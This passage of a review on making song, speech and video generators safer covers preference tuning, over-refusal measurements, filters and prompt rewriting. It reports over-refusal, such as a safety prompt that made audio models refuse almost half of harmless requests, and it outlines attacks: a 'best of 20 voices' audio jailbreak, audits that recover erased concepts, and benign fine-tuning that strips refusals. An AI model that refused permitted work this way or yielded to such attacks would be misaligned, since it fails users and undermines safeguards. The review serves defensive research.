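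| 5 of 6 tools (Gao and colleagues) | Tools with complaints about wrongful blocks | Harmless requests that worked |
| Over 250,000 refusals (Gao and colleagues) | Requests for US campaign images that ChatGPT refused before the 2024 election | All such requests, and how many refusals were mistakes |

Of the 3,725 items in Terrecon's collection, 981 (26%) met its criteria, but that share depends on the words Terrecon searched for. The share of Reddit posts that were relevant, 22%, also depends on the keyword search.

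Examples are still useful for other purposes. One hateful song is enough to show that a filter can fail, and a dozen can help developers see how it fails. Developers can also turn the examples into test requests and count the results, much as ADL later did when it gave the same 50 prompts to four video tools.

The companies could estimate both kinds of error from their own records. Sampling blocked and accepted requests separately would work better than a simple random sample, which would include only about ten harmful requests in 1,000 if 1% were harmful. People who know the genres could judge the lyrics and recordings, and the companies could then weight the results by each group's share of all requests. Harmful songs would still be rare among the accepted requests, so the reviewers would need a large sample of accepted requests or a second filter to pick out likely cases.

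## Trials of training methods and filters

A developer who knows how a generator fails can retrain the model or add a filter. Researchers have tried both on models that take speech as input, and filters on video generators. Developers of song generators have published trials of tuning for accuracy and musical quality but seemingly not for safety, so most of the evidence comes from related systems.

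### How preference optimisation works

Suppose a generator makes two versions of the grandmother's birthday song. Version A contains every word of the lyrics, while version B garbles the second verse. With A marked as better, preference optimisation makes A more likely and B less likely. *VCE* (2025), which deals with safe image generation, gives the standard formula, called direct preference optimisation:

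loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(A) ÷ *p*₀(A)) − log(*p*(B) ÷ *p*₀(B))])

Training lowers this loss, where *p* is the probability the model currently assigns to a recording and *p*₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts.

At the start of training, *p* equals *p*₀, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training, A is three times as likely as before and B is a third as likely. The bracket is then log 9, or 2.2. With β at 0.5, σ is 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29.

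The loss depends only on the gap between the two versions. If A became half as likely and B an eighteenth as likely, the loss would also be 0.29, even though the model had become worse at producing A, the good version. *EmpDPO* (2026), a study of emphasis in synthetic speech, found that training on this loss alone degraded both kinds of recording, so it added ordinary training on good recordings.

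For a generator that predicts tokens, the probability of a recording is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) gives this formula for speech. A 30-second clip from SongGen has 12,000 tokens, and the formula does not distinguish the garbled ones from the rest. If version B is also slower, training will push the model away from slow songs too. Denoising generators need a different calculation, which compares how well the model removes noise from each version.

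In text models, a safety pair usually consists of a refusal, marked as better, and a harmful answer to the same request (*Addition by Subtraction*, 2026). Text models are commonly trained on such pairs, but *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports severe overfitting, meaning that a model learns its training pairs better than the general rule behind them.

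### What song generators are tuned for

In *LeVo*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2025) tuned a song generator with three sets of pairs. A language model wrote 20,000 lyrics, and the generator made several songs from each.

For lyric accuracy, the researchers transcribed the songs and paired those that differed by more than 40 wrong phonemes. For prompt following, another model scored how well each song matched the requested style, and the scores in each pair had to differ by a clear margin. For musicality, people ranked songs made from 4,000 of the lyrics. The researchers trained a model on those rankings and used it to pick about 60,000 more pairs.

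They tuned a separate copy of the generator on each set, then averaged the weights of the three copies:

| Tuned for | Wrong phonemes | Match with written prompt (higher is better) | Predicted enjoyment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6% | 0.31 | 7.70 |
| Lyric accuracy | 6.5% | 0.30 | 7.72 |
| Following the prompt | 10.3% | 0.34 | 7.75 |
| Musicality | 11.2% | 0.32 | 7.78 |
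| All three, averaged | 7.2% | 0.34 | 7.78 |

Each copy improved most on what its pairs compared, and the copy tuned for musicality became slightly worse at singing the right words. Tuning for quality is therefore unlikely to make a model safe as a side effect. The first set of pairs works against safety, as does rewarding speech models for reading text faithfully.

Lei and colleagues acknowledged that people could use LeVo to make deepfake audio or other harmful content. They promised constraints and usage guidelines with the public release, but their tuning doesn't address harm.

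A developer could add safety by tuning a fourth copy on safety pairs and choosing how much weight to give it in the average. These pairs would have to be more accurate than LeVo's musicality pairs, for which the researchers accepted an accuracy of just over 80%. At that accuracy, nearly one in five safety pairs could reward the harmful version.

### What a safety pair for songs would need

No published trial appears to have tuned a song generator on safety pairs, so the following is a proposal. The two recordings in a pair should differ in only one feature, because the model can't learn from the formula which of several differences mattered.

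| Request | Better recording | Worse recording | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condolences to flood victims | Slow piano, steady voice | Slow piano, singer barely holding back laughter | Delivery |
| The same lyrics, style left open | Slow piano | Circus march | Music |
| Birthday song for a clown | Circus march | Slow piano | Music, with the opposite verdict |
| Song about a classmate, lyrics left open | Praise for his goalkeeping | Mockery of his stammer, same tune | Words |

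The training data includes the clown's song because a model trained only on the flood songs could lower its loss by avoiding circus marches altogether. A model trained on both has to learn that the march is wrong for the flood lyrics.

The classmate's song works only when the generator or its planner writes the lyrics. If the user supplies the mocking verse, a kind song fails LeVo's accuracy rule because it would contain far more than 40 wrong phonemes. The developer would have to remove such requests from the accuracy pairs. It would also have to decide what the better output is, because a song generator has no standard way to refuse. It may be simplest for the planner to refuse in text before any singing starts.

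Speech researchers already make pairs of the first kind to improve expressiveness. *Emotion-Aligned Generation in Diffusion Text to Speech Models via Preference-Guided Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier method that pairs recordings of the same text and marks the one with the requested emotion as better. Its own method pairs two candidates a single denoising step apart, so they differ slightly in delivery but not in words. The same technique might produce closely matched pairs of sung recordings.

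Delivery also varies by degree, from gentle teasing to contempt, but a pair records only which version is better. *Emo-LiPO* (2026) makes a similar criticism of emotional speech training and proposes ranking lists of recordings by intensity. Annotators ranking songs this way would probably disagree often, as the Punjabi annotators did about sentiment.

### Matched questions and over-refusal

Researchers have tested models that take audio input on closely matched examples that differ in wording. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) took 700 harmful questions and had GPT-4-Turbo change one to three words in each to make it harmless. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them. They then used a text-to-speech system to turn both versions into audio.

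The researchers tuned three Qwen models to begin a refusal after the harmful questions and an ordinary answer after the harmless ones. For comparison, they repeated the training with unrelated harmless questions. The models refused 8.0% of harmless test questions on average after training with matched questions, against 14.2% with unrelated ones. A model that learns from matched questions can't simply refuse everything that mentions killing or drugs. However, the unsafe rate was slightly higher with matched questions, most clearly in the oldest model (7.6%, against 2.1% with unrelated ones).

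They then tried a method that changes the model's internal representations directly. For each question, the last layer of the model produces a list of numbers from which it predicts the first word of its answer. The researchers measured how this list changes, on average, between a harmless question that the model answers and a harmful one that they had told it to refuse. They kept the parts of the change that make "I", as in "I'm sorry", a more likely first word. Calling the result Δ, they trained the model towards these targets:

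- harmful question: original numbers + Δ
- harmless question: original numbers − Δ

A penalty discouraged large changes to the weights. The table compares this reshaping with the simpler tuning on matched questions. The unsafe rates are for spoken questions that came with a written instruction.

| Model | Unsafe: before | Simple tuning | Reshaping | Over-refusal: before | Simple tuning | Reshaping |
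|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7% | 7.6% | 7.5% | 1.1% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 6.2% | 2.2% |

Reshaping prevented about as much harm in two of the models and somewhat less in Qwen2-Audio, while over-refusal rose by only 0.9 percentage points on average. Training took about 35 minutes on two data-centre GPUs. The oldest model's score for helpfulness in conversation fell from 6.0 to 5.4 out of 10, but the other two models' scores hardly changed.

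Safety tuning can also make a model less safe. Tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on 1,400 complete questions and safe answers raised its unsafe rate from 10% to 34%.

The results are good for plain questions, but Yang and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. The harm was also always in the words, so the trial can't show whether reshaping would make a model respond to a cruel tone of voice.

### Training a model to respond to the voice

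Some of the same researchers later did vary the voice. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first looked for where a model loses information about the speaker. In both Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, simple classifiers could recover the speaker's age, gender and emotion well from layers 0 to 6. From layer 7 onward, their accuracy fell as information about the meaning of the words became stronger.

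The researchers therefore retrained only layers 0 to 14 of 28. They wrote 4,500 neutral sentences with GPT-4.1 and recorded each in two contrasting voices, such as a child's and an adult's. They paired the two recordings of each sentence with different suitable answers, so the model could succeed only by using the voice. During training, an extra classifier also predicted the speaker's characteristics from layer 14.

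One test used 70 questions, none of them included in the training, that are safe for adults but risky for children, such as how to repair a broken lamp. When a child's voice asked them, the share of suitable answers rose after training from 7% to 97% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4% to 99% in Kimi-Audio. But the child voices came from the same speech service as those used in training, and were apparently the same 11 voices, so real children might be harder for the models to recognise. In a separate test of gender, Kimi-Audio's score fell from 96.5% to 68.5% with voices from a different service.

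The models improved less at responding to emotion, though this matters more for songs. The share of answers that suited the speaker's emotion rose from 31% to 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 37% to 81% in Kimi-Audio. The published scores also deduct a point for each answer that fits the wrong emotion, so the share of those answers can be calculated. After training, it was about 24% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 18% for Kimi-Audio, and a song checker with the same weakness would mistake many sincere performances for mockery.

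The training took about 70 minutes on two graphics processors and lowered general helpfulness by about one point out of 100. It is the nearest thing to a trial of the proposed delivery pairs, but the models took in audio rather than generating it, and they learned from model answers instead of preferences between recordings.

### A filter and a safety prompt on ten models

Developers who can't retrain a model can still filter its input or give it a written safety instruction. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared these two defences on ten open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. The filter, VoiceShield, checks the recording before it reaches the model. The averages were:

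| Defence | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, average of five jailbreaks | Unsafe, best of 20 voices | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 28.0% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 4.4% | 19.0% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Safety prompt | 0.3% | 7.7% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

The "best of 20 voices" jailbreak repeats a request with different accents, emotions, ages and speeds, and succeeds if any version works. The VoiceShield filter barely helped against it, but stopped nearly all jailbreaks that stated their aim openly. The safety prompt worked against every type of jailbreak but made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. AOR-Bench found the same side effect when a system prompt stressed safety.

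For plain requests, the prompt prevented about seven harmful answers per 100 harmful requests but eliminated 29 useful answers per 100 harmless ones. Harmless requests are far more common in practice, as in the example of a million songs, so the prompt would eliminate many more useful answers for each harmful one it prevented than if the two kinds of request were equally common. The prompt makes more sense where jailbreaks are frequent.

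Neither defence is slow. VoiceShield took 0.14 seconds, and blocking a request saved time overall because the model didn't have to answer it. Feng and colleagues didn't test any defence that retrains the model, and they used different requests from the reshaping study, so the figures can't be used to rank the two approaches.

### Removing unwanted material from a generator

Preference tuning makes some outputs less likely. Another approach tries to remove what the model learned about a subject.

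Bendali, Ferroum and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to reduce profanity in generated lyrics by filtering the training data. In *Raply*, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write rap. They scored songs by the number and severity of their swear words and dropped those above a threshold, leaving 10,748 of 15,282. The model trained on the remaining songs had a profanity score of 0.008, compared with 0.02 for one trained on all of them, and it rhymed slightly better. It still swore occasionally. A threat without swear words would have passed the filter, and the researchers didn't measure what the model lost by not training on the other 30% of the songs.

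Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *No Encore*, tried to make a trained music generator unlearn some of its training pieces. They wanted musicians to be able to withdraw their work, so the test concerned copyright. They used a small version of MusicGen, which generates instrumental music, and about 500 pieces from its training data. One method ran the training in reverse on those pieces, and the other paired their descriptions with random music.

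Kim and colleagues measured quality by how far the generated music was from real recordings, so a larger distance is worse. With either method, the distance rose by only 16% for the pieces to be forgotten but roughly doubled for other music (from 4.9 to 9.5 and 9.9). The methods therefore did more damage to the music they were supposed to leave alone, and Kim and colleagues conclude that, in their current form, the methods are not effective for music.

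Image researchers have better methods for erasing ideas from a generator, but these have two weaknesses that matter for songs. According to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), most of them reduce a complicated idea to the numerical representation of a single phrase. That may be enough for a particular object, but mockery in a song can consist of kind words, a jolly tune and a suppressed laugh. Removing any of these would also remove a great deal of harmless music. The erasure may also be superficial. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* that tests which bypass the text prompt can recover supposedly erased ideas from inside the generator. Their own method allowed about a fifth as many successful attacks as the best earlier one.

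There appears to be no published attempt to remove a harmful idea, as opposed to protected music, from a song generator.

### Filtering finished audio

AudioGuard, the filter that Kang and colleagues built alongside their collection of harmful recordings, checks finished audio in two ways at once. One part listens for features such as a child's voice, a public figure's voice, gunfire or screams. The other transcribes the speech and classifies the text. Written rules then combine the scores, for example:

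block if (public figure's voice ≥ τ₁) and (misinformation ≥ τ₂)

The operator sets each threshold τ and can change a rule without retraining either part. This matters when harm lies in a combination, because neither condition would be enough alone.

Kang and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if it was right about both the sound and the words. AudioGuard averaged 87% across seven tests, compared with 74% for Gemini 3, the best general model they tried. Most of that lead came from three tests the researchers built for this study, where AudioGuard averaged 87% and Gemini 3 averaged 61%. On the four existing tests, one of them by some of the same researchers, the averages were 88% and 84%. AudioGuard was built around the same categories as the three new tests, so the smaller lead is probably a better guide to how it would do elsewhere. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip and Gemini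 3 took 3.2, including the time to send the clip to Google.

The filter covers speech and sound effects. For the flood song, a developer could write a rule that blocks condolences sung in an amused voice, but would first need a reliable detector of amusement in singing. An accuracy of 87% combines missed harm with wrongly flagged recordings, so it doesn't show how many harmless songs such a filter would block. The results Chen and colleagues reported for a text check on synthetic speech also don't show how much harmless speech it would block.

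### Rewriting video prompts

A filter can change a request instead of blocking it. *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrites prompts before they reach a video generator. It targets prompts that seem harmless but lead to a harmful scene, such as a prompt for two men arguing in a car park. The generator has to fill in what happens next, and may add a fight.

TrajShield uses a language model to separate the setting from the action and to predict a beginning, middle and end. It scores each stage for three risks: harm in the scene itself, escalation since the previous stage, and harm that would follow if events continued. If the highest score passes a threshold, TrajShield rewrites the action from that stage onwards and leaves the setting unchanged. For example, it might turn an argument into a tense verbal standoff.

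The researchers tested it with 700 harmful prompts from T2VSafetyBench, 50 in each of 14 categories. The average unsafe rates were:

| Generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pixverse 5.5 | 70.0% | 15.6% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.9% | 18.1% |
| Kling 2.1 | 51.4% | 17.6% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.9% | 18.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.3% | 16.0% |
| Sora 2 | 90.7% | 20.9% |

On Sora 2, a list of banned keywords lowered the rate only to 82%, a text classifier to 68%, and a general instruction to clean up the prompt to 52%. Human judges gave nearly the same figures as the automatic one. The method had little effect where a generator rarely produced the harm without it. For copyright, the rates for Kling and Veo rose from 12% to 14%.

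The effect on harmless users is less clear. With 300 prompts about everyday activities, the videos matched the prompts about as well as before and moved as smoothly, but such prompts are unlikely to trigger the filter. A better test would use thriller makers' prompts, since a director who wants the argument to end in a fight would get the standoff instead.

TrajShield also works only on the prompt. If the generator adds jeering laughter to an innocent scene, nothing in the method will remove it.

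### Tuning and filtering compared

A filter can act only on the material it receives, which is the spoken request for VoiceShield, the prompt for TrajShield, and the finished recording for AudioGuard. Tuning can in principle affect everything the model generates, including delivery, but only if the training examples isolate the right feature. Tuning also produces no separate verdict that a company could log or a user could challenge.

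Anyone can run a published model without its filters, and *OPSD-Erase* (2026) cites this as a reason to change the weights. Further training on harmless data can weaken such changes, depending on which data is used. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, the share of harmful requests to which Kimi-Audio gave unsafe answers rose from 5% to 87% after training on harmless recordings whose words were closest in meaning to harmful requests. It stayed at 5% after training on the same number of randomly chosen recordings. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the share was 23% after training on harmless recordings that only sounded similar to harmful ones, and 9% after training on those with similar meanings.

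The audio encoder stayed frozen during this training, and the models could still distinguish harmful requests internally, but they had stopped refusing them. Choosing training recordings that are unlike harmful ones largely avoided the problem, but a musician who adapts a downloaded song generator to their own style would have no reason to screen their recordings this way. Nobody appears to have measured whether a song generator's safety tuning would survive that adaptation.

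Different mistakes also affect different people. When a filter blocks a request, the user at least knows and may be able to appeal. A user of an overcautious tuned model may just get a blander song, and if a program rewrites a prompt, the user may never learn why the video is wrong. When unlearning damages a generator, everyone who uses it gets worse music, including people who never asked for the forgotten pieces. Harm that goes undetected mostly affects people who don't use the generator, such as the boy whose classmates share a song about his stammer. He can't adjust the threshold, and his case won't appear in the company's figures unless someone reports the song.
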